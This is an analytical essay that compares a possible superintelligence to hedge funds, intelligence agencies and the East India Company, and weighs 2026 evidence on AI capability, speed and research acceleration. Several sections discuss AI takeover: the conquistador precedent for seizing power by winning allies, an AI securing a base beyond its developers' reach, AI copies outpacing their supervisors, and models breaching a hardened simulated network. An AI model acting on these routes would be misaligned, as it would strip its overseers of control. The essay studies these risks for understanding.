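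Long-Term Capital Management had staff at least as distinguished, including Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics. It looked for pairs of similar bonds whose prices had drifted apart, bought the cheaper one and bet against the more expensive one. The expected profit on each pair was tiny, so the fund borrowed heavily. It returned about 40% a year to its investors in 1995 and 1996. At the start of 1998 it had about $4.7 billion of its own capital and almost $130 billion of assets, or about $27 of assets for every dollar of capital.

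At that ratio, a 1% fall in the value of the assets costs 27% of the capital. A 2% fall costs 54%, and because the debt has not shrunk, the fund then has about $58 of assets for each remaining dollar of capital, roughly double the earlier ratio. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt. Frightened investors everywhere moved into the safest bonds, and the gaps that the fund expected to close widened. It couldn't sell quickly without pushing prices further against itself, and other firms that had copied its trades were selling too. The fund lost about $4.6 billion in under four months. In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought its creditors together, and fourteen banks and brokers put in $3.6 billion to take it over.

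They wound the fund up over the next year or so and got their money back with a modest profit, which suggests that many of its predictions had been right. It failed because it could not hold its positions until those predictions came true. Lenders willing to wait longer would have helped it more than better forecasts of bond prices, though a wiser firm with the same forecasts would have borrowed less.

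Cummings suggests one way these institutions could strengthen each other. He asks why an agency like the KGB would not hack a hedge fund such as Renaissance, trade on what it stole and so escape arguments with politicians about its budget. He thinks the scheme would be hard to detect if the spies kept it modest. They would also have to keep it modest because they would be competing with Renaissance for the same limited profits.

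### Famous successes and ordinary institutions

People who compare an AI to a large project nearly always choose the Manhattan Project or Apollo, and seldom the Super Collider. Successful projects come to mind more easily, and this selection effect makes success seem more common than it is. Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of very large projects whose work Cummings cites, collected data on more than 16,000 projects for his 2023 book with Dan Gardner. Only 8.5% met their targets for both cost and time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

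Luck alone will produce some impressive records among investment funds. If 10,000 funds each have an even chance of beating the market in any year, about ten will beat it ten years running. Medallion's record is much too long and too large to explain this way, so it almost certainly reflects skill. The phrase "like an investment firm" sounds impressive because of exceptional funds like Medallion, whose record doesn't show what a typical investment firm can do.

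The public record may have the opposite bias for intelligence agencies, making them look worse than they are. The error about Iraq led to public inquiries, whereas many successes remain classified. Cummings mentions the KGB's penetration of the CIA and the long American failure to understand the Soviet economy, both of which became public.

A defender of the comparison can answer that typical institutions are irrelevant, because a superintelligence would by definition outdo the best humans and so should do at least as well as the best-run project. The average project, on this view, fails because of human failings such as wishful budgets and poor management. There is a lot of truth in this. If Groves and Mueller made as much difference as Cummings thinks, a system that managed better than either of them could rescue many projects that would otherwise fail.

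But the cases above differ in more than the ability of the people involved. The Super Collider lost its political support, and Long-Term Capital Management ran out of credit. A superintelligence might be good at winning votes and reassuring lenders, and would then have a better chance than the humans did. But we would need separate evidence that it had these skills, because the physicists and economists in these examples were brilliant and lacked them.

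### How current AI does at the same kinds of work

In 2026 there is no need to rely on analogy alone, since researchers have tested AI systems on parts of what these institutions do.

Intelligence agencies collect secrets partly by breaking into computer networks, and some AI models have done this in a simulation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The task, described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), was to gain control of the company's research systems by recovering the scrambled form of an administrator's password. The models began with access to the network but no login details or instructions on how to proceed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded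 in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Progress had been fast. No model had completed AISI's earlier, easier network until April, when Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

The test conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation. The network's machines had automatic protection, but there was no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. Help Net Security reports that a wrongly configured router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking in from outside. The models therefore showed great skill at getting through a hardened network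 that nobody is watching. An intelligence agency would also have to choose the target, stay hidden for months and decide whether the information in the stolen files was true.

Forecasting is closer to that last kind of judgement, and investment firms depend on it. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments that compare AI forecasting programs, or bots, with its best human forecasters. The spring 2026 round had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the summer, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

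As teams, the bots and the professionals are now about equal, but the best individual people are still ahead, since four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots did much worse than a team of the best ten and lost to the professionals by 12 points.

Some of these systems already make money. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, for the first time. The company FutureSearch had used its AI to bet on the prediction market Kalshi, where its $100,000 had grown by 6% since June. A developer at another company, Preseen, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

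The second figure is an example of the selection effect, because a list of a market's best returns leaves out everyone who bet $35 and lost it. A 55,000-fold gain that began from almost nothing also could not continue for long, since somebody has to take the other side of every bet. FutureSearch's 6% is a better indication of what a competent AI forecaster earns, but it covers only a few months, and Long-Term Capital Management had several excellent years before it collapsed.

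No public test has an AI run something like the Manhattan Project, but two measure how well AI does the kinds of office work such a project needs. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance jobs, in fields such as architecture, product design and data analysis, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of jobs. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of GPT-6 Astra. Despite this large improvement in thirteen months, the best model still falls short on more than half of the jobs.

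The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In the November round (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*), none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the graders' scale and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts. They had trouble picking out the most important findings, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

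### An institution with uneven departments

GPT-6.2 Astra therefore broke into a defended network every time but never met the standard a small research group sets for its own staff. Smaller gaps of this kind exist within technical subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics when it came out but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Ethan Mollick, a management professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, calls such uneven ability "jagged". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he tests the new model on tasks as different as hacking a small keyboard and launching a business. He concludes that it is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

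Comparing an AI to an institution encourages readers to imagine that its abilities are more even than they may be. Readers assume that an agency has competent lawyers, translators, accountants and analysts, because a real agency that lacked any of them would soon hire some. Evidence that an AI excels at one department's work then seems to show that it can do the whole agency's work.

This can be misleading. Suppose an operation needs ten kinds of work, all of which must go well, and an AI succeeds 99% of the time at nine of them and 40% of the time at the tenth. If the failures are independent, the whole operation succeeds about 37% of the time. Making the AI perfect at the nine would raise this only to 40%, while improving the tenth to 80% instead would raise it to 73%.

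However, the AI may be able to try again. If it can tell that it has failed, and the consequences of failure are small, three attempts at the tenth task give it a 78% chance of at least one success. This helps explain the pattern in the results. A model attacking a network gets a clear signal when it has the right password, so it can keep trying until something works. A model choosing the main finding of a research report gets no such signal, and it will stop too early if it rates its own work above better work. By this measure, such a system is better suited to designing a bomb than to judging whether Iraq has one, because a test explosion shows whether the design works, while there may be no way to check the judgment until after a war.

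People can also do the work that an AI does badly. A criminal group or government that used AI to break into networks could choose the targets and read the files itself, so the AI would not need to resemble a whole agency to be dangerous. AI is also improving quickly in its weak areas, as the Remote Labor Index and the forecasting scores show. This unevenness is not evidence against the possibility of a superintelligence, which would by definition have few weak areas, but it means a system can match an agency's best hackers well before it can do its analysts' work.

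## Has one institution ever held the powers of state, industry and finance?

The English East India Company came closest to holding all three powers. It started in 1600 as a group of London merchants, and two centuries later it ruled much of India, with its own taxes, courts and army. It is therefore the best historical test of the comparison with a combined institution. Its powers strengthened one another, but within a few years of gaining them all it had presided over a famine and run out of money.

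### What a company-state was

A *company-state* was a chartered trading company that also governed territory and waged war. Elizabeth I's charter gave the English East India Company a monopoly of England's trade with Asia and let it make laws that did not conflict with England's. Later charters let it raise its own forces and make peace with non-Christian rulers from 1661, and mint coins from 1677. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) traces the results through the records of 16,740 meetings of the Company's directors and shareholders. European governments granted such powers because they wanted trade and conquest in Asia without paying for or managing them.

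The Company raised its money from shareholders. From 1657 it kept their capital permanently, and investors who wanted to leave sold their shares to someone else. This let the Company pay for forts that took decades to earn back their cost. The historian Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* that it also behaved like a government early on. In 1689 the directors told their council in Bombay that revenue mattered as much as trade, because revenue would "make us a nation" in India.

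Industry was the weakest of its three powers. The Company mostly bought cotton and silk cloth from Indian weavers who worked at home, and for most of its history it hired its ships. The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602 and closer to its own government, controlled more production. It built about 1,500 ships in its own yards. In 1621 it conquered the Banda Islands, then the world's only source of nutmeg, and killed, enslaved or drove out most of the inhabitants. It then had slaves work the plantations. It collapsed under its debts in the 1790s, and the Dutch state took over what was left.

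Most chartered companies achieved much less than these two. A Scottish company that tried to found a colony in Panama in 1698 lost most of its settlers and its money within two years.

### How the Company took Bengal

In 1717 the Mughal emperor gave the Company a licence to trade in Bengal, and ten years later the province supplied 70% of the Company's trade. As the empire broke up, Bengal's governor, the nawab, became nearly independent. In 1756 the nawab Siraj ud-Daulah captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive sailed from Madras with Company troops and Royal Navy ships, and retook it in January 1757.

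Some of the most powerful people in Bengal also wanted to be rid of the nawab, including the Jagat Seths, the province's leading bankers, and Mir Jafar, one of his commanders. They agreed with Clive to put Mir Jafar on the throne. At the battle of Plassey in June, Clive had about 3,000 soldiers, of whom 2,100 were Indian, and the nawab had about 50,000. Most of the nawab's men served under commanders who had joined the plot, and they stood aside. Plassey was therefore closer to a coup in which the Company supplied some of the troops than to the victory against huge odds that people often describe. As nawab, Mir Jafar paid the Company enormous sums and gave Clive £234,000.

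The Company won a harder battle at Buxar in 1764, against the emperor and two of his allies. The next year the emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes in return for an annual payment. Nobody had counted the taxpayers, but Srivastava puts their number at 10 million, about twice the population of England. Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company had 20 million subjects.

After 1765 the Company's powers reinforced one another much as the composite comparison supposes. Taxes paid for soldiers, most of them Indian, who conquered more land to tax. Taxes also paid for the cloth that the Company sold in London, so it could send less silver to India. Indian bankers lent it money for its wars. By 1769, according to Clive, the army had grown to 50,000. The historian William Dalrymple, whose argument Common Dreams reported in August 2026, puts its nineteenth-century peak above 200,000.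 The writer Gautam Mukunda puts it at about 260,000 in Investor.bg's *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, a Bulgarian version of his Bloomberg column. Both say it was about twice as large as Britain's own army.

### What joining the powers did not solve

The Company's employees were supposed to make money for its shareholders, but many had gone to India to make their own fortunes. The Company paid them badly and let them trade within Asia on their own account. After Plassey, they claimed that the Company's exemption from Bengal's customs duties also covered their private trade in goods such as salt and tobacco. Their duty-free trade ruined Indian competitors and cost the nawab revenue. When a later nawab, Mir Qasim, responded by abolishing the duties for everyone, the dispute led to a war in 1763, which the Company fought partly to protect its employees' private businesses.

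The sociologist Emily Erikson has argued that private trade also helped the Company before 1757, because captains seeking their own profits found new ports and markets. But it is still a clear case of the *principal–agent problem*, the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to serve your aims when you cannot fully observe what they do.

Distance made the problem worse, because a letter to India and the reply took ten months, long enough for officials there to start and end a war. In August 1782 the directors agreed to dismiss Warren Hastings, the governor-general, but in October they changed their minds. Hastings heard about the dismissal and prepared to resign. The following March he sent the directors a furious letter about the decision they had reversed five months earlier. The directors had also told him to stay out of disputes between Indian powers. In 1784 he justified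 intervening in Delhi by arguing that the emperor's authority was too fragile for him to count as a power.

The worst failure was the Bengal famine. The rains failed in 1769, and by the end of 1770 at least a million people had died, perhaps as many as ten million. The Company kept collecting taxes and increased them. Hastings reported in 1772 that at least a third of the population had died, yet the Company had collected more in 1771 than in 1768. Farmers who died could no longer pay tax, so this was a bad policy even for a body that cared only about revenue. But officials who hoped to go home rich in a few years had little reason to think about Bengal's future.

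The taxes did not make the Company secure either. In 1767 it agreed to pay the British government £400,000 a year, and within three years it couldn't afford to. Srivastava blames corruption, the cost of its wars and the loss of American tea sales to Dutch smugglers. By 1772, seven years after acquiring the revenues of Bengal, it needed a rescue. The prime minister, Lord North, offered £1.5 million with conditions.

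### How Parliament took control

The directors said at first that they would rather refuse the money than accept the conditions. They had allies in Parliament. According to Mukunda, nearly a quarter of the House of Commons held the Company's shares or took its pay in the 1770s, while Dalrymple puts shareholders alone at about 40%. North got his act passed but avoided the question of who owned Bengal. Parliament took another 85 years to remove the Company's powers.

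| Year | What Parliament did | What the Company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Created a governor-general, with some authority over all the Company's settlements | Its territory, army and monopoly |
| 1784 | Appointed six commissioners to supervise its government of India, and forbade wars of conquest | Its trade and the daily work of governing |
| 1813 | Opened trade with India to competitors | Its monopoly of trade with China |
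| 1833 | Ended its trading altogether | The administration of India |
| 1858 | Gave its territory and army to the Crown | Little besides its shares, until it closed in 1874 |

The ban on conquest had little effect. The Company fought Mysore twice more in the 1790s and took Delhi from the Marathas in 1803. It lost India only after 1857, when many of its Indian soldiers rebelled and the British government feared losing the colony.

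Dalrymple concludes that "states can master corporations", even those with armies. The Company's history supports this, but the state that mastered it was Britain, which had chartered it and could refuse it money. The state of Bengal had tried to master it in 1756 and failed. The act of 1858 replaced the Company's rule with Britain's, so Indians still had a foreign ruler.

### Conquest as a precedent for AI

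Most writers who mention the Company when discussing AI compare it with the firms that build AI, not with the AI itself. The political scientist Allison Stanger does this in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Raj* (2025), which warns of "unelected digital sovereigns". Dalrymple does too, though he grants in DT Next's *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled* that technology firms have no standing armies and have conquered no territory.

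The best-known argument that compares an AI to a conqueror uses examples of smaller groups. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, made it in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), in response to people who thought an AI could take over the world only if it became stronger than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and overthrew an empire of several million people within about two years. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and seized the emperor at a supposedly peaceful meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

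According to Kokotajlo, each conqueror began with a tiny fraction of his opponents' resources, had only moderately better technology and strategy, knew little about the place he was invading, and quarrelled with his own side. Cortés even had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. So an AI might not need "god-like technology", or even any new physical technology. Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain the conquests, because 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment would probably not have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more practice at this kind of conquest. An AI would lack that practice, but he suggests that greater intelligence might make up for it.

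In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror wins one battle, gains allies, and uses them to win the next. People join partly because they expect others to join.

Critics replied that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of "chaos & disruption", then withdrew the caveat after reading three histories. He points out that disease played no part in Albuquerque's victories. But the caveat fits the other two cases well. Smallpox killed the Aztec emperor Cuitláhuac in 1520, before the final siege of his capital, and Pizarro arrived during an epidemic and a civil war. The caveat also fits Bengal, which fell while the Mughal Empire was breaking up. Albuquerque, who was helped by neither disease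 nor political turmoil, took ports rather than empires. Kokotajlo overstates even this success by saying that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513. Albuquerque failed to capture Aden that year, so he never closed the Red Sea to rival traders.

Another objection is that most of Cortés's force was not Spanish. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. A commenter on the talk pointed out that Mexico's peoples were already enemies of one another and looked for allies of their own, and that the Spanish then ruled through local elites for years. For the Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, the war was partly their own war against the Aztecs. The size of the original force is therefore a poor measure of what the conquest needed, though this does not refute Kokotajlo, who thinks that takeovers work by winning allies.

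Not every expedition succeeded. Kokotajlo estimated that between six and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. To the charge of cherry-picking, Kokotajlo replies that three such conquests from one small region in one period can't be a coincidence. They are good evidence that the Europeans had some advantage, but they do not show how often a small force with a similar advantage would win.

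### Which of these conditions would an AI share?

Cortés and Pizarro took over much larger societies without the combined powers of a state, an industry and a bank. The East India Company had much more of those powers, but it took 157 years to get from its charter to Plassey. A group therefore doesn't need to resemble the composite institution to take over a much larger society, and resembling it doesn't ensure a quick takeover.

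All these conquerors needed local people, and at first an AI would too, if only for electricity and money. Those people could help an AI take over without wanting it to. The Jagat Seths, for example, wanted a friendlier nawab, but they helped bring about a century of Company rule.

An AI might eventually depend less on human allies than the Company did. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, the researcher Carl Shulman used the conquistadors to argue that human factions might do much of the work of subjugating humanity. He added that an AI able to make its allies' weapons far more effective would need fewer allies. The Company never stopped depending on Indian soldiers, many of whom rebelled against it in 1857.

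An AI would probably avoid some of the Company's internal losses, because its copies could exchange messages in seconds and would not be trying to build personal fortunes. It is less clear whether they would coordinate or find other ways to work against one another. The principal–agent problem could also still arise between the AI and its owner. The directors in London depended on people who knew far more about India than they did, and who could reinterpret an order or act before the next one arrived. An AI's owner can read its messages at once, but an AI that works much faster than its supervisors could still do a great deal before anyone objects.

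The Company also had a safe base, which an AI running on its developers' computers would lack. When Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab of Bengal, took Calcutta, he could not reach the Company's directors, shareholders or ships in London, and the Company returned within months. The AI's developers and their government start in a position like Parliament's, which could set conditions because the Company depended on it. If the AI secured a base somewhere else, they would be in the nawab's position, unable to reach that base.

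## How much would higher speed achieve?

Writers who compare an AI to an institution nearly always add that the AI would be faster. The East India Company's directors waited ten months for a reply from India, whereas copies of an AI could answer one another in seconds. An organisation can get more done in a year by having more workers or by having each one work faster, and the results can be very different.

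*Serial speed* is how fast one line of thought or work proceeds. Suppose an intelligence agency has a thousand intercepted letters to translate. A thousand translators can finish in the time it takes to translate one letter. But if each letter is in a cipher whose key is in the previous letter, the letters have to be deciphered in order. Most of the translators will then have nothing to do, and only a faster codebreaker would help.

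An institution can hire more people, but it has few ways to speed up work that must be done in sequence. It can look for quicker staff, but it won't find an analyst who thinks thirty times as fast as the others, however much it pays. It can also give staff better tools or remove some of the approvals they wait for. Running three shifts a day at best triples the hours that go into a problem, and something is lost at each handover.

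A company that runs an AI can buy both more copies and faster ones, within limits. Faster chips speed up every copy. The company can also run fewer copies and give each one more hardware, which makes each faster. A chart in *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story and published by Kokotajlo and four co-authors in April 2025, shows this trade-off. In the forecast, 200,000 copies run at 30 times human speed in March 2027, and 300,000 run at 50 times human speed by September.

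### Ten times or hundreds of times?

Amodei has given several figures for AI speed. In 2024 he estimated that each copy of an AI model would work at 10 to 100 times human speed, because AI systems could already read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20 seconds. In January 2026 he wrote that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than people, but in the same passage he described his "country of geniuses" as taking ten cognitive actions for each one of ours.

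The most likely reason for the lower figure is that actions take time that faster thinking doesn't shorten. Suppose a person spends nine minutes thinking and one minute waiting for a program to run or a colleague to answer. An AI that thinks 300 times as fast does the thinking in under two seconds but still waits the full minute, so it finishes about ten times as fast as the person. Ten may also just be a cautious round number for a thought experiment.

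AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines the 30-fold speedup in *AI 2027* as finishing coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time, however fast the AI thinks or writes. That figure already allows for some waiting, so it may describe a faster system than "hundreds of times" does.

### Why 200,000 copies might only quadruple progress

In the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain has an AI by March 2027 that writes code better than any person. It runs 200,000 copies, which AI 2027 counts as equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. Matching that labour at normal speed would take 1.5 million such coders. Yet OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, meaning its discovery of better ways to train AI, becomes only four times as fast, which AI 2027 attributes to bottlenecks and diminishing returns from extra coding.

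Total progress speeds up even less. In the scenario, about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from growing computing power. If algorithms improve four times as fast while computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, total progress is about 2.5 times as fast.

A formula named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl shows how so much labour could achieve so little. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes *S* times faster, where

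S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With *s* = 30 and *S* = 4, *p* is about 0.78. A research project that used to take 100 days would contain about 78 days of work that the copies can speed up. The other 22 days would go on things like waiting for experiments to finish and deciding what to try next.

| Speed of the copies | Days for the work they speed up | Days for everything else | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
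| Human speed | 77.6 | 22.4 | 100 days |
| 10 times | 7.8 | 22.4 | 30.2 days (3.3 times as fast) |
| 30 times | 2.6 | 22.4 | 25.0 days (4 times as fast) |
| 300 times | 0.3 | 22.4 | 22.7 days (4.4 times as fast) |
| No limit | 0 | 22.4 | 22.4 days (4.5 times as fast) |

Going from 30 times human speed to 300 times saves little more than two days. If the copies stayed at 30 times and somebody halved the other 22 days instead, the project would go about seven times as fast as originally.

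This is only an illustration, and *AI 2027* did not get its estimate from the formula. Amdahl's law in this form leaves out parallel copies, which could prepare hundreds of experiments at once. It also treats the project's steps as fixed, but a researcher with almost unlimited code available might choose different ones, such as testing ideas on much smaller models.

The later months of the scenario suggest that those 22 days matter more than speed. By September the number of copies has risen by half and their speed by two thirds, but algorithmic progress has gone from 4 times the human rate to 50 times. The main change is in the model's quality. The March model is a superb coder with mediocre judgement about which ideas are worth testing, while its successor is better than any human at AI research overall. Under the simple formula, copies running at 50 times human speed could produce a 50-fold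 gain only if they sped up everything, including experiments. So the scenario must also rely on parallel work and a much better choice of experiments.

Some critics think even the smaller gains are too high, because AI research needs computing power for experiments and extra researchers don't supply any. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander, answers that even if adding researchers didn't help, increasing the serial speed of the same researchers "has to count for something". The team also asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but no additional computing power, and most said somewhat faster. Their answers are reasonable support for a modest gain. Alexander's claim that small gains would build on one another until superintelligence arrived within about a year comes from working through the scenario, not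 from the survey.

### What intelligence cannot hurry

Amodei discussed bottlenecks in his 2024 essay, well before *AI 2027* appeared. He rejects both the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world almost at once and the idea that slow experiments and slow societies would make it nearly useless. Borrowing a question from economics, he asks how much more intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. Another worker, for example, adds a lot on a farm with plenty of land but little on a farm with one small field. Amodei names five things that can limit what more intelligence adds.

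| Limit | Example | Possible way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and each experiment may depend on the last | Laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals |
| Shortage of data | Physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them | A bigger accelerator |
| Complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Slightly longer forecasts at most |
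| Human constraints | Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials | Better-run trials, or science that makes them less necessary |
| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

In the last column, Amodei answers people who treat these limits as permanent. He expects the limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first, then to matter less as it finds ways around most of them. This is plausible, but each workaround takes time and may run into a different limit. For example, the physicists behind the Superconducting Super Collider knew how to get more data, but Congress cancelled the machine.

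Amodei expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. That is only a tenfold gain from millions of AI geniuses who each work at 10 to 100 times human speed, which shows how strong he thinks the limits are. He trained as a biophysicist, so his forecast is an informed guess, but he doesn't derive it from a model.

Mathematics has hardly any of these limits, since a proof needs no animals, accelerators or permits, and AI has advanced very suddenly there. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes watching one model solve one open problem after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks AI research could see similarly sudden progress as soon as 2027, though he grants that it depends more on experiments.

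### What AI companies measured in 2026

AI companies now give their models a large share of their research work, which provides some direct evidence of how much the extra labour achieves. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. An agent that can monitor a training run all night saves less time if a person still has to launch it.

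The agents' hours have grown much faster than the models' benchmark scores. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the same figures, says that the agents' work rose from half a working day per researcher each day to 5.7 working days, an elevenfold increase. Since August 2025, OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year on an index that combines many benchmarks, only about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of the usual rate, 14 points. The index may not show the agents' full effect yet, because they did little of the work for most of that period. As late as June they worked fewer hours than the human staff, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

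OpenAI also asked research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive.

Staff at Anthropic report much larger gains. Users of its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026) adds that METR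 considered the staff's answers very weak evidence, partly because individual gains can differ from the gain for the whole company.

Amdahl's law shows how both figures could be roughly right. If researchers do half of their work 12 times as fast and the other half at the old pace, they work only 1.8 times as fast overall.

Some evidence suggests that the bottleneck is less strict than this. Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what each researcher achieves. Some colleagues at METR disagree, and the calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

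The discussion of Kwa's argument on LessWrong explains why the amount of code is informative. Suppose coding used to take half a researcher's time, and every result needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could produce only twice as many results, and so only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code means either that researchers are using code to replace other effort, for instance by testing ideas they would once have had to think through, or that much of the new code is worth little.

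Progress in *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text, has also accelerated. OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which here measures how badly its models predict company code they have not seen. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. It began to fall much faster in 2026 and is now below 0.8.

This striking change is weak evidence about what AI labour contributes. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. The earlier period is also a low baseline. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because OpenAI's improvements came from later stages of training.

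### The revised forecast

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have twice compared events with their AI 2027 scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace they had forecast, and in July they raised this to about 75%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from METR's later study of Anthropic, that AI now speeds up the company's overall progress by a factor of 1.7, a speedup that would be five months ahead of the scenario.

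They stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress depends on more than labour. Algorithms would have to improve 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to speed up that much, if they supply half of all progress, as in *AI 2027*.

All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. The forecast does not depend entirely on further acceleration, since extending the recent trend in a straight line also gives a date before the end of 2027.

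But even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November. AI may be advancing faster than they thought, or the new measurement may be wrong. METR's report was the biggest single reason for the revision, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says it saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this.

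Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks, which favour tasks with clear right answers. He looks instead at the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% reliability. That length grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* would suggest. This does not contradict METR's finding, because Naam measures what agents finish alone, and Anthropic's staff told METR that most of their gains came from AI assisting people. Progress could therefore double even if unaided agents fall short of forecasts. But a superhuman AI researcher would have to work without people, so Naam's figures are more relevant to that forecast.

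## Would many copies of an AI work as one organisation?

In the *AI 2027* scenario, 200,000 copies of one AI do research together. The same number of people would lose much of their work to *coordination costs*, the time, information and effort needed to make many workers act together. Mowshowitz expects copies of a model to be almost perfectly coordinated. If so, they would achieve far more than 200,000 equally able people. Whether he is right depends on what causes these losses among people and which of those causes copying removes.

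### Why organisations lose effort as they grow

Frederick Brooks managed the development of an operating system for IBM in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he explained why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. The existing staff have to stop work to train the newcomers, and everyone then has more colleagues to consult. Among *n* people there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 people form 45 pairs and 20 people form 190.

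A workforce of 200,000 contains about 20 billion pairs of workers. If every pair talked for one minute a year, each worker would spend about 3,300 hours talking, nearly twice a normal working year.

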